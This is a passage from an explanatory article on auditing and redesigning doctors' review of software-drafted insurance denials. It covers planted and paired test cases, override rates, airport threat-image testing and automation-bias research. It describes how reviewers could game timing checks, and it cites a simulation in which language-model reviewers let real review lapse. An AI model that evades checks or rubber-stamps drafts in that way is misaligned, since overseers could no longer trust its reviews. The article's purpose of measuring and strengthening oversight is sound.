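HHS OIG lists its three recommendations to CMS as implemented. CMS issued guidance on insurers' own criteria by September 2023, directed insurers to address manual and system errors by December 2024, and updated its audit protocols by July 2025. HHS OIG does not appear to have repeated the study, so it is unclear whether the share of wrong denials has fallen. CMS could find out fairly cheaply, because its auditors already check samples of denials, though it does not calculate an error rate from them. If CMS drew some of the files at random and published the results, it could track the rate from year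 to year.

### Allowing for disagreement between experts

Doctors often disagree about borderline cases. The four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted about Little John Cupp's heart procedure split three to one. A single expert checking a careful reviewer's decisions would therefore count some disagreements as errors.

Suppose 20 of an insurer's 1,000 denials are wrong, and an expert who re-reviews them misjudges 5% of cases. The expert will probably recognize 19 of the 20 wrong denials, but will also object to 49 of the 980 correct ones. The measured error rate would then be 6.8%, when the true rate is 2%. If a second expert had to agree with each objection, and the two made their mistakes independently, two or three of the 49 false objections would remain.

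Experts' mistakes aren't independent. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Doctors with similar training may also misjudge the same cases, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would be if their mistakes were independent. A panel discussion like HHS OIG's lets one physician point out a page the others missed, but it also lets a confident one sway the rest, so it is better to record separate opinions before any discussion.

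Those separate opinions also provide a standard for judging the insurer's reviewers. Suppose two experts disagree with each other in 10% of cases. If each expert disagrees with the insurer's decisions about as often, the reviewers are doing roughly as well as another expert would, but if the rate is 18%, they are doing worse. The sample for this comparison must include approvals, because a sample of denials contains only one of the two decisions a reviewer could have made.

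Like CMS's accuracy check, a re-review can't show that the reviewer didn't read the file if the denial was correct. To find out what a reviewer contributes, an auditor has to compare the software's errors with the ones the reviewer corrected.

### The override test

Suppose a reviewer has signed 2,000 decisions prepared by software and overridden its recommendation three times. Experts then re-review a random sample of the recommendations and find 8% of them wrong, which implies about 160 errors in the 2,000. The reviewer caught at most three of them, or about 2%, and fewer if any of the overrides was a mistake.

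This conclusion holds even if the 8% estimate is well off. If the experts found 20 errors in a sample of 250, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 12%. The reviewer would then have received between about 100 and 240 wrong recommendations and caught at most 3% of them. If half of the apparent errors were matters of opinion, the reviewer would still have caught no more than 3 of 80, or 4%. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because a reviewer who normally caught a tenth of errors would make three or fewer overrides in 160 erroneous cases less than once in ten thousand times.

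The auditor needs to make sure the comparison is fair. If the insurer sends this reviewer only simple cases, the software's error rate in those cases may be well below 8%. The experts should also count a recommendation as wrong only if the file contained the necessary facts at the time.

A result of 2% means that the reviewer adds almost nothing, but we can't tell why from the result alone. The reviewer may never open the files, may read them with too much trust in the draft, or may notice errors and find it too much trouble to correct them.

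### How many planted cases an auditor needs

An auditor can test how a reviewer responds to a known error by planting a case. The auditor takes a file on which several experts agree, attaches a draft with the opposite result, and adds it to the queue at a random time. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants cases, but not which ones. A reviewer who signs the wrong draft fails that case. The auditor also needs planted cases with correct drafts, because without them a reviewer who rejected half of all drafts at random would seem to catch half the errors.

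If a reviewer catches a share *c* of errors, the chance of missing *n* in a row is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest *n* that would be surprising, meaning that this chance is no more than about one in twenty.

| Share of errors a reviewer normally catches | Misses in a row | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.03 |
| 33% | 8 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 14 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 29 | 0.05 |

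Five misses in a row are fairly good evidence that a reviewer catches fewer than half of such errors. Fourteen in a row are fairly good evidence that the reviewer catches fewer than a fifth. But in a group of 100 reviewers who each catch half, about three would miss five in a row through bad luck, so an insurer should not discipline anyone on that evidence alone.

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes more cases than showing that it is very low. A reviewer who catches 50 of 100 planted errors probably has a true rate between 40% and 60%. With 25 cases, the range would be about twice as wide.

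### What airports have learned

Airports have used planted cases for decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A security officer who suspects something presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added the item. If it did, the officer has to inspect the bag again without the added image. The European Union requires extra training for officers whose scores are too low.

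In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed almost 1.2 million projected images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The software aimed to add an item to 2.9% of bags. To find out how many images it takes to tell good officers from poor ones, the researchers estimated the scores' *reliability*, the share of the variation between officers that reflects real differences and not chance. If the images were difficult enough, about 100 per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The researchers recommend 0.8 when scores have consequences for the officer, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images.

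An insurer could collect that many results in a reasonable time. If 2.9% of cases were planted, as at the airport, a doctor reviewing 15 cases an hour would see a planted one about every 2.3 hours. Seeing 14 would take less than a week of full-time reviewing, 100 almost six weeks, and 214 about twelve.

Officers' scores on the projected images also predicted how well they detected real items. When testers tried to carry actual prohibited items through the airport's checkpoints, the officers found 79% of them. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding an item.

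But the officers did better on projected images than on real items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting an officer who detects 90% of the images to detect 90% of actual threats. They cite earlier research in which officers found about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because the officers improved or came to recognize the images. Once most officers were near the maximum, the scores no longer distinguished them well. An insurer that kept using the same easy cases would have the same problem, and it might be tempted to keep using them because high scores look good to a regulator.

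Preparing the whole case in advance probably helps. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, studied both checked and cabin baggage. According to Buser and colleagues, the scores were reliable for checked baggage, where officers saw complete prepared images, but not for cabin baggage, where software added items to passengers' own bags. Scores for cabin baggage were also very high, which may explain part of the difference in reliability. Testers can also inspect complete images beforehand, discard unrealistic ones, and include harmless bags to measure false alarms.

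Planted cases can also show when reviewers get tired. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, describes a study in which officers with a high workload detected fewer projected items after only ten minutes, and their performance then fell faster as the shift went on. An insurer could check whether its doctors miss more planted errors late in the day or when the queue is long.

### Errors that are too easy

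A planted error is useful only if it resembles the errors the software makes. Suppose half of an insurer's requests are simple and half are complicated. The software errs on 1% of the simple requests and 9% of the complicated ones. Dr. Lin misses 10% of the errors in simple requests and 70% of those in complicated ones.

If an auditor plants errors equally in both kinds of case, Dr. Lin will miss 40% of them. But 90% of the software's own errors are in complicated cases, so she misses 64% of the software's errors. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the software's own errors by their miss rate on errors that testers planted independently. Here the ratio is 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the checker tends to fail in the same cases as the software, and that a test with planted errors overstates the share of the software's errors the checker catches.

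An auditor can avoid much of this problem by using errors the software actually made. The auditor can find them through a re-review, then show the same files and drafts to other reviewers.

### Planting cases in a medical queue, or replaying old ones

Mistakes in the test could do more harm in an insurer's queue than at a security checkpoint, where an officer can inspect a bag again in seconds. The insurer could send a planted denial as a real letter, or a reviewer could call a doctor's office about a patient who doesn't exist. Putting a false draft on a real patient's request would be especially dangerous, because the reviewer might sign it and the insurer might send it.

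The insurer should therefore create complete fictional patients and block any letter or payment for them. It also has to keep these cases out of its published figures and the data used to train its software. Somebody should be ready to answer if a reviewer calls a patient's fictional doctor, since an unanswered call would reveal the test and penalize the most careful reviewers.

Even a harmless planted case takes time from patients who are waiting. At the airport's rate, testing would use about 3% of the reviewers' time. Unless the insurer lowered its quotas to match, the test would add to the time pressure.

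Planted cases might make reviewers more attentive to real patients, because they make errors less rare and give reviewers feedback on what they missed. If so, the reviewers' scores would not show how they worked before testing.

The safer alternative is to *replay* old cases. An auditor takes requests the insurer decided months ago, removes the names and decisions, and has reviewers decide them again outside the live queue, using the same screens and drafts. No patient is waiting for the answer, and the auditor can choose cases that a re-review found the software got wrong. A doctor who handles hundreds of cases a week is unlikely to remember one from last year.

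The drawback of a replay is that reviewers know they are being tested. They may open files they would normally leave closed, and their decisions don't count toward a target like naviHealth's. Poor results are therefore strong evidence of a problem, but good results are only weak evidence of how reviewers decide in their normal work. An auditor could reduce the difference between the test and normal work by keeping the usual quota and comparing the time each reviewer spends per case with the live logs.

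### Changing one decisive fact

A reviewer can pass many planted cases by being generally suspicious of the software. Paired cases are harder to pass without considering the patient. For example, in one version of Ben's request for a scan, his doctor's notes record eight weeks of physical therapy, and in the other they record three. Everything else is identical, including the software's draft, which recommends a denial because the payment data show no therapy.

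| Decision with eight weeks | Decision with three weeks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Deny | The reviewer took the therapy into account |
| Deny | Deny | The reviewer followed the draft or missed the therapy |
| Approve | Approve | The reviewer ignored the therapy or did not apply the six-week rule |
| Deny | Approve | The reviewer misread the notes or guessed |

Unlike an ordinary file, the pair shows whether a different fact would have changed Dr. Lin's decision. If she denies both versions, the eight weeks of therapy made no difference to her, however long the log shows she had the notes open. This is the most direct sign a test can give that she did not assess the case. Her correct denial of the three-week version is not, on its own, evidence that she assessed it, since a doctor who signs every draft would also get it right.

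The auditor first has experts confirm that the chosen fact decides the case and that no other valid reason for a denial remains. The same reviewer can see both versions several weeks apart, in random order and among other cases. If reviewers are likely to recognize the second version, the auditor can instead randomly split them into two groups and show each group one version. Suppose 14 of 20 reviewers approve the scan with eight weeks of therapy, and 2 of 20 approve it with three. The difference is 60 percentage points. Perfect reviewers would produce a difference of 100 points, and reviewers who always sign the draft would produce zero. With groups this small, the true difference could be from about 35 to 85 points.

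The auditor also needs pairs of cases that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the name of the clinic. If a reviewer decides the two cases differently, something other than the relevant facts is affecting the decision. One pair is not enough to judge a reviewer, because someone flipping a coin would get both versions of Ben's case right a quarter of the time, and anyone can fail once by overlooking a line.

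An auditor can help locate the problem by changing where the decisive fact appears. If reviewers approve Ben's scan when the software's summary mentions the therapy but deny it when only the notes do, they are probably relying on the summary. If they deny it even when the therapy appears at the top of the screen, better summaries will not help, and the auditor should look at targets, quotas and the effort of overriding a draft.

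The auditor can reverse the test for a patient like Clara by keeping her condition the same and changing only nH Predict's forecast from 17 to 24 days. If reviewers end coverage more often when they see the shorter forecast, the forecast is influencing their decisions.

### Research on which evidence decides a case

It can be hard to choose the decisive fact because the same fact may matter in one case and not in another. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision if the applicant has a job, but an applicant without a job is ineligible regardless of residency. The researchers call evidence decision-critical if changing it could change the decision while the rule and the other evidence stay the same.

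To study this, they had a language model edit single pieces of evidence in cases about contracts and eligibility rules, for example by deleting, reversing or weakening a statement. As controls, they rephrased statements or added irrelevant ones. This produced 6,913 pairs of cases. They used such pairs to train a small language model, then had it judge whether a given piece of evidence in an unedited case was critical.

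The trained model was right on about 68% of 207 test items, compared with 64% for the best competing method and 59% for always answering "not critical". The model did much better at a different task, predicting whether an edit had changed the decision when given both versions and the original result. It averaged 91% across the edits that changed the decision and those that didn't. However, it predicted changes after harmless edits more often than a competing method did.

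Zhang and colleagues tested language models, not human reviewers, and their rules only combined conditions with "and" or "or", while medical necessity is rarely that simple. Their results therefore don't show that paired cases work as a test of doctors, though their controls are worth copying in such a test. They also found that a model can predict decisions well without recognizing which evidence could change them, which is a reason not to infer from a reviewer's accuracy that they considered the facts. Software like this, with an accuracy of 68%, could suggest facts for an auditor to vary, but a doctor would have to check each one.

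### Choosing a test

An auditor with little money can start with the insurer's existing records and re-review a sample of cases only where those records look suspicious. Planted and paired cases make more sense once the auditor has a specific question about how reviewers work. None of the tests of reviewers would reveal that an insurer had raised its threshold for automatic approval, because the doctors might treat each case as before. To detect that change, the auditor needs the software's settings or a re-review that compares denied requests with similar ones the software approved.

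| Test | What it detects best | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity test and event log | Unopened files and batch sign-off | Inattentive reading, pressure from targets | Little, if the insurer provides its records |
| Re-review | Wrong decisions, including those due to facts a summary left out | Correct denials that nobody assessed | Experts' time for several hundred files |
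| Override test | Reviewers who almost never correct the software | Whether the cause is unread files, automation bias or the effort of disagreeing | Almost nothing after a re-review |
| Planted cases | Unread files, automation bias and fatigue in daily work | Errors unlike the planted ones | About 3% of reviewers' time, plus writing cases and protecting patients |
| Replayed cases | Failure to catch errors the software really made | Carelessness and target pressure that disappear during a test | Reviewers' time outside the queue |
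| Paired cases | Decisions that ignore a decisive fact or follow a forecast | Facts the auditor did not think to vary | Experts to write and check both versions, and enough reviewers or pairs |

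## Designing a review whose signature means something

Suppose an insurer tests Dr. Lin with paired cases and finds that she denies Ben's scan whether his notes record eight weeks of therapy or three. The insurer then has to change how she works or stop claiming that she reviews each case. Researchers have tested some possible changes, mostly outside insurance, but reviewers and managers can turn any such change into another formality.

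### Recording a judgment before the draft appears

In this design, Dr. Lin first reads Ben's file without the software's draft and records whether she would approve, deny or ask for more information. She sees the draft only after that, so it can't anchor her first answer. If the two answers differ, the case deserves another look. Baum and Laux recommend making such disagreements visible when the same person has to run a process and oversee it.

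The order in which reviewers see the software's advice and form their own judgment matters most when the software is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked volunteers to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before giving their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards.

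Seeing the software's opinion first can help when the software is good. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed cases with an AI system that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and the others 82%, a difference that could be due to chance, but they did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored close to 90% by itself, so doctors had good reason to follow it. When the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent opinion seemed to drift toward the doctor's. An insurer should therefore have the software finish its draft before Dr. Lin enters anything.

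The option to ask for more information also matters. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people answered questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Merely displaying the advice nearly stopped them from saying they didn't know. They were correct about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. A medical director who doesn't know should call the patient's doctor, and a confidently worded draft makes that call less likely.

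Asking reviewers to judge a case first doesn't always work. In its summary of earlier experiments, *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that interrupting people, such as by making them commit to an answer, reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three such methods failed among 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

The main drawback of having reviewers examine a case before they see the system's output is the extra time. According to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, radiologists looking for lung nodules took about 78 seconds longer per scan when they read it before seeing the AI's marks, though the estimate is uncertain and the true difference could be zero. For a reviewer with four minutes per case, 78 seconds would add about a third to the review time.

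Dr. Lin can also defeat the design by entering "deny" every time. If she sees only requests the software declined to approve, she can guess what the draft says. An insurer could mix in requests the software has already approved, without labeling them, and let those approvals stand whatever she answers. If she denies most of these too, her first answers are probably guesses.

### Requiring reasons for agreement too

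Reviewers let some errors through because rejecting a draft takes more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures attributed to AI. Participants who had to supply a correction for each figure they rejected missed more errors than the others did. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

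An insurer that requires reasons only for disagreement will therefore probably get fewer overrides, both good and bad. Requiring a reason for agreement too should make the effort more equal, though Beck and colleagues did not test this. If each reason takes a minute to write, a doctor who signs 60 denials a day will spend an hour a day writing reasons.

Dr. Lin could paste in "criteria not met" or let the software write a better explanation. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends explicit, documented confirmation before an AI recommendation enters a medical record, but a confirmation with no further content is just another sign-off. Asking for a specific finding, such as "no record of therapy on pages 1 to 64", would be better. Like a foreclosure affidavit, it is a statement about what the signer checked, and an auditor can prove it false.

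Software can make this kind of checking faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check whether a creditor has met the requirements to win a case the defendant has not contested. Users checked each requirement separately, such as whether the defendant had agreed to the debt. The tool improved their accuracy by 6.0% and reduced their time by more than 25%. An insurer could build a similar tool for coverage criteria, but if it overlooked Ben's therapy notes, Dr. Lin might be less likely to search for them.

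### Limiting how many cases a doctor may sign

A doctor who reviews cases for six hours a day can handle 72 cases at an average of five minutes each. A daily limit of 72 gives reviewers time to read each case but no incentive to do so. Dr. Lin could still sign all 72 by ten in the morning, and her manager could start treating the limit as a quota. An insurer could also count a batch of fifty claims as one case, or let several people use one doctor's login.

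Patients may also wait longer if the insurer doesn't hire more doctors. A regulator could prevent this by treating any request as approved once its deadline passes. The insurer would pay for some unnecessary care, but it would have a strong reason to hire enough reviewers.

### Sending a random share to a second reader

If 5% of Dr. Lin's decisions go to another doctor, and she doesn't know which, she has a reason to take care with all of them. The sample has to include cases where she agreed with the software, since those contain the errors she missed. Suppose 8% of drafts are wrong. In 20 working days at the limit of 72 a day, she signs 1,440 decisions, and 72 of them get a second reading. If she accepts every draft, a careful second reader will disagree with her about six times a month.

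Settling disagreements adds to the work of review. Many breast screening services have two people read each mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculates that replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut total reading time by 32.1% but increase the number of arbitration readings, which settle the final result, by 60.3%.

The second reading becomes a formality if the reader sees Dr. Lin's decision, works from the same AI summary, or has the same quota. Colleagues may also be reluctant to criticize each other, so the insurer should hide the names or use doctors from another organization.

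### Storing what the reviewer saw

Besides helping an auditor, a record of what Dr. Lin had on her screen might make her more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. This evidence is indirect, and a record that nobody examines is unlikely to affect her.

The insurer can limit the cost by storing references to document versions instead of images of every screen, though it still has to protect the additional medical information. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in pathology, lists recording a doctor's reasons for overriding the software as a common feature of tested designs. The insurer also needs to record when doctors agree with the software, because a record of overrides alone leaves out the cases where a doctor accepted a wrong answer.

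### How reviewers can game a minimum time on screen

An insurer worried about fast signatures might disable the "sign" button until the file has been open for four minutes. Dr. Lin could still open ten files at 10:00, answer her email, and sign all ten between 10:04 and 10:05. The log would record at least four minutes for every case, and the average would satisfy a capacity test.

If Dr. Lin opens ten files together and leaves each open for four minutes, her log shows 40 minutes of review in five minutes of actual time, and an auditor can catch this by adding up the times. If the insurer then allows only one open file at a time, she can open a file, read the news for four minutes, then sign, and her log will look normal. If the insurer requires her to scroll to the last page, she can do that without reading the file.

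A reviewer who can properly assess a simple case in forty seconds has to wait more than three minutes for the button to become available. Because the working day is fixed, this wait leaves less time for difficult cases.

Time is a poor measure of attention even when nobody is gaming it. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds both on figures they judged correctly and on figures they got wrong. But slower participants did somewhat better once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. A very short time can therefore be a reason to investigate, but the insurer should use planted cases or second readings to judge whether Dr. Lin notices errors.

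### Removing targets tied to the software's output

A coordinator who faces discipline for exceeding a forecast has a reason to follow it even when Clara needs more time. Taking the target out of individual performance reviews removes that reason. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people followed the AI's wrong advice less when they were rewarded for correct answers and penalized for wrong ones. But in the emissions experiment, a small bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Neither experiment tested a penalty for departing from a forecast.

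Without the target, the insurer would lose a simple way to notice coordinators who approve unnecessarily long stays. It could instead compare forecasts with actual stays across thousands of patients, and judge individual coordinators by second readings of their cases. Deleting the target from the handbook would achieve little if managers kept asking at weekly meetings why Clara was still in the nursing home.

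### Openly automated denials

When a fixed rule decides a case, the insurer could stop claiming that a doctor reviewed it. Ben's letter would say that a computer denied his request and that no doctor read his file. It would explain that the plan covers the scan after six weeks of physical therapy and that the insurer's payment records show none. Ben or his doctor could send a therapist's note or call a number, and a person would decide within two days.

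This would be more honest than Dr. Lin signing without reading the case, and more useful to Ben, because he would know which fact to correct. The insurer would also apply the same rule to everyone, so a flaw such as ignoring self-paid therapy would affect many people and be easier to find and fix.

It could also be much cheaper. In the earlier example of the $350 blood test, full review cost the insurer an average of $375 per claim. If half of the claims deserve payment, every wrongly denied patient sends a correction, and each correction costs $20 to handle, the average falls to $185 (0.5 × $370) and every patient still gets what they are owed.

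But if only one in ten wrongly denied patients responds, the average falls to $18.50, so the insurer saves more by making its letters confusing. Patients may be least able to respond if they are ill, don't read English well, or have doctors with no staff for paperwork. A regulator could require insurers to ask the doctor's office for the missing fact before denying, and to check a random sample of denials that nobody corrected.

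The insurer also can't list a missing fact in the letter if it doesn't know the fact is relevant. If Ben has a warning sign that justifies an early scan, a letter about therapy may not prompt him to mention it. And if the software relies on a statistical score instead of a rule, there may be no single fact he could correct.

The law also prohibits many medical denials of this kind, including in Medicare Advantage and in states such as California and Arizona. Under a self-funded employer plan, an automated first denial may be legal unless the plan documents state that a medical director will decide.

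Lawmakers have a good reason to be cautious about removing these bars on automated denials. Requiring a doctor's time makes a denial more expensive, which protects patients even when the doctor adds little. Cigna paid for nerve tests automatically until it had a cheap way to refuse them. If automated denials were legal, they might replace some denials that doctors now sign without reviewing the case, but insurers might also use them to refuse claims they now pay.

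### Software that may approve but not deny

Mello and colleagues' proposal to use AI only for approvals avoids much of this risk, because a person must still assess any request before the insurer refuses it. Its effect on the number of denials depends on where the insurer sets the threshold and whether the reviewers read the files. The table uses the invented EviCore figures for 1,000 scans.

| Process | Files a doctor reads | Denials |
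|---|---|---|
| Doctors review everything | 1,000 | 135 |
| Software approves scores of at least 95%, doctors review the rest | 500 | 125 |
| Software approves scores of at least 75%, doctors review the rest | 200 | 80 |
| Software approves scores of at least 75%, doctors sign denials for the rest unread | 0 | 200 |
| Software approves scores of at least 75% and openly denies the rest | 0 | 200 before corrections |

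Automatic approval can't lead to more denials than reviewing every request, provided that reviewers don't become stricter with the requests they still see. With a threshold of 75%, 200 requests are left for doctors to review, and doctors who read the files approve 120 of them. If the doctors sign without reading, patients get the same 200 denials as they would under openly automated denial, but aren't told that nobody read their files.

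Automatic approval also makes the reviewers' work harder. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not just on their competence. If the software removes the easy requests, an average of four minutes per request may no longer be enough.

Labels can affect how closely people look. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged ones. The tagged images were probably easier to read, so the label may explain only part of the difference. For an insurer's reviewer, a request's presence in the queue acts as a label.

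A rule that lets software approve but not deny should therefore also require the insurer to report its approval threshold and any changes to it. Otherwise the insurer could increase denials by raising the threshold, without breaking the rule.

### Is human review mostly reassurance?

Some researchers doubt that a better workflow would solve the problem. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. On this view, Dr. Lin's signature can be worse than no signature, because without it a regulator would have to ask whether the software was good enough to deny care by itself.

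Prison officials in Catalonia use a program that estimates whether inmates will reoffend, and they can change its assessment. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, the officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. These figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it, because an 18% chance may be high compared with other inmates and the officials may have had good reasons to agree.

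*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* describes how early advice, shortened information and a heavy workload can reduce actual review without changing the reviewer's formal authority. The test used a simulated welfare office where language models played the reviewers, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often people behave this way.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, but they warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To achieve that, they recommend at least three layers of people: those who check individual outputs, those who look for patterns and repair the system, and those who enforce the rules.

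The two sides agree that naming a human reviewer is not enough. The critics are right about signatures whose effect nobody has measured, but their case against redesigned review is weaker. Experiments show that the order of information, the effort needed to disagree and sometimes incentives can change how many errors people accept. But most of those experiments were short and many participants were not professionals, so it is unclear whether the gains would last through months of routine work in an insurer's queue. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls for testing whether people can still detect errors after repeated exposure to a system.

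*READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, handles the disagreement sensibly by treating the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. An insurer using this approach would count Dr. Lin as a safeguard only to the extent that she catches errors. If she corrects 3 of 160 wrong drafts, removing her would let at most three more errors through, but if she corrects 100, the insurer has a good reason to keep her and give her enough time.

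### Which decisions justify the cost

Ghanem suggests five criteria for deciding where software security needs people: how serious an error would be, whether someone can reverse it, how urgent the decision is, how easily someone can verify the decision, and whether an adversary might exploit the system. For insurance denials, the seriousness of an error, its reversibility and facts outside the coded data matter most.

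A simple calculation covers the stakes. Review is worth its cost if

*e* × *c* × *L* > *r*

where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, *L* is the patient's loss from a wrong denial, and *r* is the cost of a review. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer catches a third of them, and a review costs $200, the loss has to exceed $12,000. If the reviewer catches two-thirds, $6,000 is enough. If five minutes of a doctor's time is sufficient, at an assumed $200 an hour, a review costs about $17 and the threshold at the lower catch rate is $1,000.

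A $16,000 nursing-facility stay meets all these criteria, but the $350 blood test does not meet them. The blood test would meet them if the rule were wrong often enough, but then the insurer should fix the rule. The dollar amount also understates the loss when a denial delays treatment, because a later payment can't always undo the harm.

| Decision | Can a later correction repair the harm? | Do facts outside the codes matter? | Suitable process |
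|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate bill | Yes | Rarely | Openly automated denial |
| Blood test already done | Mostly, by paying the bill | Sometimes | Payment, or openly automated denial where legal |
| Ben's back scan | Partly, but he has to wait | Yes, his therapy notes | A request for the missing notes, then individual review |
| Clara's nursing-home stay | Often not, if she goes home too early | Yes, almost entirely | Individual review without the forecast, and a second reader before any denial |
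| Heart procedure for a patient short of breath | Possibly not | Yes, almost entirely | Individual review by a heart specialist |

Breast screening offers some evidence that people can safely leave easy cases to software. In the nationwide mammography study, AI tagged 56.7% of images as normal. If radiologists had not read those images, the cancer detection rate would still have been an estimated 16.7% higher than in the control group. This supports automatic approval of simple insurance requests better than automatic denial, because an insurer that wrongly approves a scan usually loses only money. The time saved would help patients like Clara only if the insurer spent it on their files instead of employing fewer doctors.
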